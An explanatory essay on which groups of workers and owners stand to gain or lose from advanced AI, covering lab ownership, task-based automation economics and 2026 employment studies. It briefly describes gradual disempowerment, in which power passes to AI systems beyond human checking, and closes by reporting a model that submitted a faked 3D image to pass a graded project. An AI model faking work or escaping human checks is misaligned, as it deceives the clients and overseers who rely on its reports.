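# Which Human Groups Will Find Their Interests Aligned with Advanced AI and Its Owners

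## What does it mean to share an interest with AI and its owners?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do with their minds, such as translating, programming or reading an X-ray. The most capable general-purpose systems, which the industry calls frontier models, come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They cost so much to build and run that few can own one, but they affect almost everyone's work. Economists have long studied who wins and who loses when machines take over work, and political scientists have studied how the winners and losers then vote, organize and bargain. Both subjects matter for AI because the owners of the best systems may gain a great deal of power, and how much they gain will depend partly on who has reason to support them.

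Two parties share an interest when a change that leaves one better off tends to leave the other better off too. Shared interests are nearly always partial. A shopkeeper and a landlord both want a busy street, but they still disagree over the rent. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system does what people want, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term from software to economies and governments. Whether a person's interests align with AI is a separate question of gains and losses, and the answer is different for the technology than for the people who control it.

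### Who the AI owners are

AI owners are the people and institutions that control frontier models or the compute they run on, or that hold large shares in firms that do. Compute means chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them. Owners include founders, big investors, cloud companies and chip makers, as well as states that can decide who gets to use a model.

People's control over a company need not match the money they have in it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of stock in the papers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed for its stock-market listing. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and pays them nothing. Another single share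 lets a trust elect most of the board. Amazon and Google hold stock that earns as much as ordinary stock but has almost no votes. Members of the public can buy the ordinary stock, but Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A teacher whose pension fund buys some of it gains when the company prospers, but she isn't an AI owner because she has no say in what the company does.

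The best-known model makers mostly do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure at $417 billion, which is income for its suppliers. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as backers of Anthropic, so Google rents compute to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

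Companies this entangled still disagree about policy, and the disagreements tend to follow the money. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell them to China. His argument, in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), is that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answers that China will build that industry whatever happens and that American chips give it a boost in the meantime. Each man's view suits his company. Nvidia loses customers under a ban, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips. (That doesn't make either argument wrong.)

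They also split over regulation. In September 2026 leading labs were asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they could not arrange alone. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) contrasts this with Huang's suggestion that the alarm over AI-driven hacking was also a sales pitch. In the same week Huang told a conference audience that the country needed no new AI laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

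Governments become AI owners in effect when they control access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented use of export-control law, and an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, noted that the order covered foreigners living inside the United States. Anthropic had the models back in service on July 1, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that followed a de facto licensing system, and the administration had still not published its framework by October. Officials can also intervene in a company's leadership. Huang resigned from Nvidia in the fall of 2026 and returned 11 days later at President Trump's behest. While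 he was gone, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping some chips that the government had cleared for China.

The owners are powerful despite quarrels like these. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judges that a handful of AI firms can now set the pace of investment across the economy, the direction of research and the terms on which everyone else gets critical inputs. But because the owners disagree with each other, a person can rarely side with them as a group. Backing one owner on chip exports or on a slowdown means opposing another.

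### An AI with goals of its own

All of these owners are people or human institutions. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be another party, and its interests could conflict with those of the company that built it.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate about AI and power usually concerns a small group of humans gaining too much of it, and they ask readers to consider that power might also pass to the AI systems. In their account, this could happen gradually, without a plot or sudden revolt. Firms hand decisions to AI because it decides faster and more cheaply, the work becomes too fast and too large for people to check, and firms that insist on checking lose business to firms that don't. Eventually the shareholders lose control like everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone, and its argument depends heavily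 on the premise that careful firms lose.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further in one respect and gives AI a permanent place in its scheme of power alongside the people, the state and enterprises. An AI can have this kind of power without having goals. A system that picks the news people see can shift opinion, for example, but the company that tuned it is still the party to bargain with. Whether an AI has goals still matters for politics, because a billionaire founder and a worker who lost a job to his product could both want AI kept under human control.

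### Complements and substitutes

Economists ask whether a new technology makes workers' skills worth more or less. A complement is a worker or asset that becomes more valuable as AI gets better or cheaper. For example, an electrician can photograph a fuse box, let an AI program suggest the fault, and start the repair sooner. A better program lets the electrician fit more repairs into a day, and customers still need a licensed person to do the physical work. A substitute is a worker or asset that AI can replace, so its value falls toward the cost of the AI. If a program translates a washing-machine manual into Spanish for a few cents, a translator who only does manuals cannot keep charging hundreds of dollars.

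Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, base a policy program on the difference between technology that automates work and "pro-worker" technology, which makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their framing implies that the outcome depends partly on choice, since developers can aim for either kind. Most jobs combine tasks that AI replaces with tasks that it helps with, so a translator who loses work on manuals may still have work in court. AI can also raise the value of some assets and lower the value of others. A field next to a power line gains value when companies want to build data centers, while a library of stock photographs loses value when a program can generate any picture on request.

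### Pay, property and dependence

Pay is one of three ways AI affects a person's interests, and the one that matters most to most people now. Kulveit and colleagues note that the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages and salaries, has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and that people can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. What pay can buy also matters, so someone whose wage stays the same is still better off if AI makes a lawyer's letter cheaper.

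Anyone who owns shares, land or a business whose value rises or falls with AI shares an interest with its owners through that property. Few people own enough of it to live on, but even a modest holding can conflict with a person's interest as a worker, as it does for an office clerk whose retirement account is full of technology stocks.

Dependence covers what a person receives because someone else chooses to provide it. The provider may be the state, through pensions, benefits or public jobs. It may also be a patron, meaning any stronger party whose goodwill the person needs, such as a company whose model runs their whole business. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows that people could stay prosperous through government redistribution or a universal basic income while labor's share of income shrank toward zero. The problem is how this would change the provider's motives.

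*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI output, compares governments that would live on AI taxes with oil states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela. Governments that live on oil money have little need of their citizens' work, and the paper argues that governments living on AI taxes would likewise lose their reason to look after citizens. It overstates its case by claiming that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two are the more instructive examples because their rulers have spent a good deal of oil money on citizens while giving them little power to insist on it. People can therefore live well on such spending and still have no remedy if their rulers end it.

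Whole countries can be dependents too. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, raises the possibility that AI firms in a dispute could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models.

### Adoption, owners and power

People who talk about being for or against AI tend to treat three positions as one. The first is wanting AI to be widely adopted. The second is siding with its owners when their interests conflict with other people's, over taxes, prices, liability or regulation. The third is accepting concentrated power, where a few people or organizations control economic, political or military decisions that others can no longer check.

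Concentrated power and concentrated wealth often occur together, but either can exist without the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, combines them, defining the risk as "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups" and counting unequal benefits as part of it. A country could have a few enormously rich AI owners whom its courts and voters still overrule every year. Another could share income evenly but have no checks on a ruler nobody can remove.

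Irene, a hypothetical tax preparer in Dayton, Ohio, uses AI software to read her clients' receipts. She wants it to do more and cost less, so she favors AI adoption. But the company that sells her the software has raised her subscription price twice and plans to offer tax filing directly to her clients. She supports a rule before Congress that would let customers like her move their records to a rival, and the company opposes it. Yet she has savings in technology shares and agrees with the company that its profits should not be taxed more. Her interests partly match those of the owners, but she clearly opposes giving them unchecked power. If the president and two AI companies privately decided which businesses may use the best models, with no appeal to a court, she would object even if her own firm were on the list, because it might be dropped the next year.

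When one fact changes, only one of her positions changes. If she loses her clients to the software, she stops wanting it adopted but keeps her shares and her opinion about taxes. If she comes to think that only one strong authority can keep dangerous AI away from criminals, she may accept concentrated power but still resent the subscription.

### Interest, preference and organized action

Irene's interest is what would leave her better off. Her preference is what she believes and wants. Organized action is what she does with others to get what she wants, such as funding a campaign or joining a strike or lawsuit. Forecasts that infer one of these directly from another will often be wrong.

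People's interests are hard to identify. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science paper, reports that current models of which occupations are vulnerable to AI differ widely in their forecasts. It suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled: many people fear for their jobs, a majority seems optimistic about AI overall, and answers vary with age group and with how pollsters frame the question. But few voters read occupational forecasts, so the public and the experts probably face the same uncertainty. People also care about more than income. A retired machinist may judge AI as a grandfather or a patriot, so his preference can differ from his financial interest without being mistaken. Beliefs can also be influenced, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend part of the gain on shaping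 public opinion and policy.

People with a clear preference may still not act on it. Suppose a rule would save ten million customers $20 a year each and cost one company $200 million. No customer has much reason to spend time supporting the rule, and each can hope that others will, while the company will hire lobbyists to oppose it. According to the same political science paper, AI's need for compute has concentrated capital and so strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Speed also puts unorganized people at a disadvantage. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI-run platforms change pay, hiring and supervision faster than workers can mount a collective response.

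Even an organized group needs leverage, the ability to win better terms by withholding something the other side needs or by harming its interests. Electricians have some leverage when a data center can't open without them, but translators of washing-machine manuals have very little, however angry and well organized they are. For all these reasons, the groups that campaigned for and against the AI industry in 2026 are not necessarily the ones with the most to gain or lose from it.

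## When does AI raise a worker's pay, and when does it replace the worker?

Two workers with the same exposure to AI can have opposite interests in it if AI raises one's pay and replaces the other. Economists mostly explain this with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks done by either people or machines.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the model using the example of making a shirt. The tasks include design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and delivery. The firm gives each task to labor or to capital (which here includes software), whichever is cheaper. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each worth an equal share of the shirt's value, and workers do 60 of them. Workers then get 60% of the value and the owners of the capital get 40%.

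Now a machine takes over ten of the workers' tasks, and labor's share drops from 60% to 50%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But the firm bought the machine because it was cheaper, so the same money makes more shirts, and more shirts mean more work on the 50 tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Workers' total pay equals the value of output times labor's share, so the value of output has to grow by 20% for them to break even. If it grows by 30%, their total pay rises about 8%, and if it grows by 5%, their total pay falls 12.5%.

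Mediocre machines can harm workers more than very good ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre ones "so-so" technologies. Their example is automated customer service, which displaces phone agents but probably saves little because the service is poor. A machine also tends to save little when the workers it replaces were low-paid.

New tasks work in the opposite direction. If the shirt maker takes up online market research and computerized design, and ten such tasks done by people replace ten old ones done by machines, people again do 60 tasks out of 100. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. By their estimates, automation reduced the demand for labor in the United States by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7% a year, while new tasks added only 0.35%.

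Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from changes in each industry's labor share instead of counting tasks. They attributed to automation any fall in that share that the prices of labor and capital could not explain. They checked the results against separate measures of automation, but their figures could still include falls caused by weaker unions or by firms gaining power over prices.

### How the average wage can rise while labor's share falls

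The average wage is output per worker times labor's share, so it rises whenever output per worker grows faster than labor's share shrinks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) show in *Tasks at work* that automation must raise the average wage if markets are competitive, firms can get all the capital they want at a steady price, and doubling every input doubles output. Under these conditions, competition holds down profits and the return on capital doesn't change, so the savings from automation go to workers.

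The gains from AI don't go to all workers. In a simple economic model of automation, a group's pay changes by the percentage growth in output minus the percentage of its tasks that machines take over. If AI raises output by 2% and takes over 10% of translators' tasks, translators' pay falls by about 8%, while pay for nurses, who lost no tasks, rises by 2%. In practice the loss spreads, because translators who no longer do manuals start competing for court work. Among 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, losing 10% of tasks to automation was associated with a 12% fall in pay relative to other groups.

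Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the average wage. The US labor share was roughly steady over the long run but fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019 on official figures. They estimate that the falling share contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a lower share would raise the average wage in all twelve industrial countries they studied. Their estimates assume competition and a particular formula for how capital and labor combine. They note that if the share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should fall too. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so AI owners may be able to limit competition.

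### Five kinds of technology

In their February 2026 paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues use the task model to sort technologies into five kinds. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on pay | Value of expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their current tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Up or down | Little change |
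| Capital-augmenting: a machine already in use gets better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: a machine takes over tasks | A robot that installs cable | Often down for the installers | Down | Down |
| Task-creating: people get new expert work | Ethernet, fiber optics and sensor-driven lighting, which someone has to plan and install | Up | Up | Up |
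| Expertise-leveling: less trained workers can do experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, with which a technician reads blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, possibly down for the experts | Up for newcomers, possibly down for the experts | Up or down |

In this scheme, only task-creating technology is clearly good for workers. Real products usually fit several categories at once. Schneider Electric, an electrical-equipment company, has an AI assistant that suggests repairs from pictures of faulty machinery, and engineers who use it reportedly finish their maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the assistant to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no wage data and concede that it could also let less experienced technicians compete for the harder jobs.

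Workers often seem to know whether a technology will raise their pay or replace them. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI in their long 2023 strike. Studios pay screenwriters to make up stories, and AI threatens to make that cheap.

A better cable stripper could lower an electrician's pay. When every electrician works faster, the price of an installation drops, and if it drops faster than output grows, the trade as a whole earns less. *Tasks at work* warns that any tool that makes workers faster at what they already do can lower their pay, especially when customers don't want much more of the product.

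### What customers do when the price falls

Suppose AI doubles what a worker produces in an hour, and the price of the product halves. The effect on hours of work depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much, and because each unit now takes half the time, hours stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.41 times as much and hours fall by 29%. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and hours double.

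Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton, probably faces a low elasticity of demand, because a household files only one federal return a year, however cheap returns become. Demand for custom software may be highly elastic, since many small businesses would order their own programs if they cost a tenth as much.

Hours of work grow only if the product's price falls far enough. If the company selling the AI charges so much that the price drops by only a quarter, then even with an elasticity of 2, customers buy just 1.78 times as much, and hours fall by 11% instead of doubling. So workers whose customers buy much more when prices fall have good reason both to want AI adopted and to fight its owners over what they charge.

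### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Which part of a job a machine takes over can matter more than how much of it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost much of their basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost the skilled tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving, which almost anyone can do.

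Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, inventory clerks' real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number nearly tripled, from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do. If computers remove the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify for it, and those who do can ask for higher pay. If computers remove the expert tasks, people without specialized training can apply, and pay falls toward what they will accept.

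A study of 303 occupations measured expertise by the vocabulary of official task descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on the researchers' own opinion of which tasks are hard. A task counted as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mainly to one field, such as masonry or ornithology. Between 1977 and 2018, relative pay fell and employment grew in occupations that lost expert tasks, while the reverse happened in occupations that lost easy tasks. Occupations whose total number of tasks grew hired more people and also paid more.

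Another possible reason the number of accounting clerks fell is that businesses need only so much bookkeeping, so faster clerks mean fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming an elasticity above 1, though they acknowledge that the explanation is plausible.

AI can raise pay or replace workers in the same trade, depending on how it is designed. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two programs for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024. One uses a hard-hat camera to follow a repair and gives spoken instructions to "any kid with a screwdriver." The other helps a certified mechanic diagnose rare faults and fills in the paperwork. An airline that bought the program for beginners would have no reason to keep paying for certified mechanics' skills.

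The kid with the screwdriver would be better off, however, if the job paid more than his last one. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving, where knowing the streets used to be worth money. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, and their earnings fell relative to the average. An occupation like this can split politically between established workers who try to keep the technology out and newcomers who owe it their jobs, so taxi drivers or mechanics may not form a single interest group.

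### Builders of AI against the workers it replaces

In their theoretical paper *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), Jackson and Kanik sort workers by their relation to AI. Substitutable workers do things that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding and translation. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "complementary", which would include an electrician who works faster with AI. Nurses, teachers and many managers form a separate group because they use AI but don't build it or compete with it.

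A company can hire a translator or buy AI for the same work, so during the changeover the translator's wage matches the price of AI. That price depends on what AI costs to build, including the engineers' wages. When Jackson and Kanik combine these two facts, the numbers of engineers and translators cancel out. The ratio of an engineer's pay to a translator's equals (*A* × *Φ*)^(1/*α*), where *A* is AI productivity, *α* is the engineers' share of the cost of building AI, and *Φ* is a constant that depends only on *α*. So for a given way of building AI, the pay gap depends only on AI productivity. If engineers account for half the cost, the ratio is (*A*/2)². The two earn the same when *A* is 2, and the engineer earns 2.25 times as much when *A* is 3.

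This weakens the case for retraining as a cure for inequality. Suppose a government retrains 100,000 translators as engineers. Engineers' pay falls slightly because there are more of them, which makes AI cheaper to build. As the price of AI falls, so does the pay of the remaining translators. The people who switched are better off, but the pay gap between engineers and translators is as wide as before.

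Well-paid groups often protect their pay by limiting entry, through licenses for example, and outsiders fight to get in. In this model the size of the groups has no effect on the pay gap, so workers instead disagree about taxes and the speed of AI progress. Engineers want faster progress, while translators want slower progress, at least until they receive some compensation. Nurses' and teachers' pay rises in line with the whole economy, so they have a milder reason to side with the engineers.

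Because total output grows, engineers could compensate translators in full and still be better off. The tax rate on engineers needed to keep translators at their old standard of living rises at first and can later fall, but the rate needed to share the gains equally keeps rising as AI improves. People who agree that translators should be compensated could therefore still disagree strongly about how much.

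In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company that monopolized AI would produce less of it and charge more. Translators' pay follows the price of AI, so they would earn more before taxes than under competition, while engineers would earn less. With the right taxes, every group of workers does better under competition, because there is more to share. But a translator who doubts that those taxes will come has some reason to prefer a monopoly.

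These results come from a model, not from measurements. The model has no unemployment, and its formula for the pay gap holds only while AI is partway through replacing the substitutable workers. The model also keeps each worker in the same group, but real engineers could become substitutable once AI gets good enough at engineering, and they would then want different policies.

### Do firms prefer to replace workers?

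Which workers face which kind of AI depends on what firms buy and what developers build. Acemoglu and colleagues think that both lean too far toward replacement. Part of their argument is that firms have too much incentive to automate the jobs of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. For example, a firm might pay its staff $60 an hour because a hit product depends on what they know, although they could earn only $45 in another job. A machine that does the work for $50 an hour saves the shareholders $10 an hour, but the economy loses $5 an hour because it spends $50 to replace labor worth $45. They cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. Managers who are at odds with a union have a further motive, because automation weakens it.

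Developers build what these customers ask for. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in the AI field whose highest goal is a machine that outperforms people at most work. They admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into replacing workers, and that their impression comes from anecdotes.

In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that it is hard to find in the paper what the market is mispricing, in the way that the price of fossil fuels left out pollution. He also defends expertise-leveling tools by comparing them to schools. Universal education ended the advantage of the few who could read, he argues, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. He doubts that anyone can tell in advance which kind a new tool will turn out to be.

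His argument about prediction is strong, and the lack of estimates also supports him. But the case of the $60 workers is a market failure, and how common such cases are is still an open question. The comparison with schools works well for society as a whole but not for forecasting politics, because a certified mechanic who loses his pay premium will oppose the tool even if it does as much good as a school.

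The best evidence for expecting new tasks comes from Acemoglu and colleagues themselves. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940, and labor's share of US income rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite constant automation. But the new work did not always go to the people who needed it. Before 1980 it appeared in factories and offices, as did the work that was disappearing. After 1980 machines mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

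Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be nearly flawless. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, and it doesn't protect workers if AI can do the new tasks too.

The same software can help workers or be used against them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that prompts cleaners through their work orders and shows them how to remove a grease stain, and they consider it potentially pro-worker. They do not say the same of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two technologies are similar and that the main difference is what the employers want from them. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

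## Which workers have gained or lost so far?

By the middle of 2026, AI had put few people out of jobs they already held. People in their early twenties looking for a first office job seem to have lost the most, but economists disagree about how much of their trouble comes from AI.

### Young workers on American payrolls

Much of the debate depends on records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's clients, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the extent to which an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do.

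From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to starting levels, young workers' employment ended 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers.

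The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. Base pay differed little between the groups. The records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

The losses are also concentrated where AI substitutes for workers rather than complementing them. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. In occupations where handing over was common (one standard deviation above average), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Where people mostly used Claude as a helper, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. One possible explanation is that AI reproduces textbook knowledge well, and beginners rely mostly on that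 knowledge.

AI may not have caused all of this. Exposed occupations tend to require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of the people now entering them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. It's hard to say which figure is better, since disrupted schooling may explain half the gap, or AI may hurt graduates because it can do what colleges teach.

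Part of the decline also reversed a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, the young workforce in exposed occupations had grown 13 points relative to that of other occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving about 17 points beyond the reversal for AI or something else to explain.

The gap is much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be zero. ADP's clients are bigger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the study, adds that the mismatch between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

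### Workplaces in Denmark and France

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, journalists and customer support staff. The researchers compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on pay and hours was about zero, and they could rule out anything larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations.

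Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did no worse than the rest, even when they paid for special software and training.

This is the best evidence that something other than AI is hurting beginners, although comparing users with non-users can miss some of AI's effects. A firm that doesn't use chatbots may still leave a junior post empty because its managers expect AI to do the work next year, or because it now buys the work from a supplier that uses AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when AI was far less capable.

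Some Danes did gain. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, where employers don't insist on formal credentials. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other workers, but too few moved to raise the average.

In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, in which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

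### Hiring, unemployment and graduates' pay

Researchers at regional banks of the US Federal Reserve also point to weaker hiring and find that layoffs play little part. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, mainly because unemployed people take longer to find a job. Economists at the Dallas Fed attribute the employment decline among young workers to fewer people, such as students, moving straight into jobs from outside the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

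Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, examined how much of the wider slowdown AI could explain by breaking down the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell most for steadily employed workers in highly exposed occupations, but they account for at most a third of the total decline. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half.

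Evidence on how recent college graduates have fared is mixed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored college majors' exposure to AI by the jobs their graduates used to take. In the Census Bureau's September edition, graduates from the most exposed majors initially lost 5 percentage points of employment and 13% of earnings, partly because they shifted into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey and found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, likewise found no connection in October between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

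These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose a marketing graduate can't find an office job and takes a job in a café. She is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll study, her lower pay shows up in the Census figures, and an unemployment survey counts her as employed.

### Gains and losses by group

Among beginners in office work, those without a college degree may have lost more than the graduates who usually feature in headlines. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that in the quarter of occupations whose exposure grew most as AI improved, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% between early 2023 and early 2026, and by about 15% among those without a bachelor's degree. Exposed jobs of this kind include bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk. *Men Are Experiencing More Job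 Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that workers without a degree also account for most of the gap in job growth between men and women.

Senior office workers have mostly gained so far. In the ADP sample, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. These gains may not last. Jason Furman, who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of roughly 35, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of its analytical work. But Casey Mulligan, a former council economist, reports that AI tools he built for two federal offices increased the demand for economists.

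Software developers and customer service staff are the usual examples of young workers losing ground, and the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* includes both. But leaving computer occupations out of the later analysis barely changes the result, so the losses extend well beyond programmers.

Freelance writers lost early. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Demand for translation and similar work also dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The evidence of a gain is therefore most direct for AI specialists. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related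 projects, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

The evidence on construction, electrical work and care is much thinner. Young workers' employment grew in the less exposed occupations, which include most of these jobs, but that doesn't show that AI helped these workers. Construction depends heavily on interest rates, and health care is one of the sectors where the ADP figures and the national surveys disagree most. None of these studies isolates what electricians have earned from building data centers.

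### What AI can do on paid projects

AI's ability to do paid work has changed much faster than employment has. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, programs that carry out jobs by themselves, on real freelance projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. They are worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

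In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1%, helped by a second agent that checked the work and sent it back for corrections. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Many of these projects are creative work, so designers and animators now face competition that the employment studies have barely measured.

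### Why the job figures lag behind

Part of the reason is that the data end too early to reflect what AI could do by November. The Danish data end ten months before the 2.5% score, and the ADP data end in June 2026.

Cost also affects whether clients replace freelancers with AI. Suppose a client has an AI agent try a $600 project first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. Assume the attempt costs $150, the most Fable 5 could spend on a project in the July test, and a person charges $50 to check the result. At a success rate of 16.1%, the client pays $200 every time and another $600 in 83.9% of cases. That averages $703, which is more than hiring the freelancer at once. At 41.3%, the average drops to $552. The client breaks even when one attempt in three succeeds, so AI can improve for a long time without affecting freelancers and then affect them quickly.

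Another AI can't simply take over the checking. Automated graders rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost three times too generously. In one project, the model submitted a faked picture of a 3D object, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the file and inspecting the shape.

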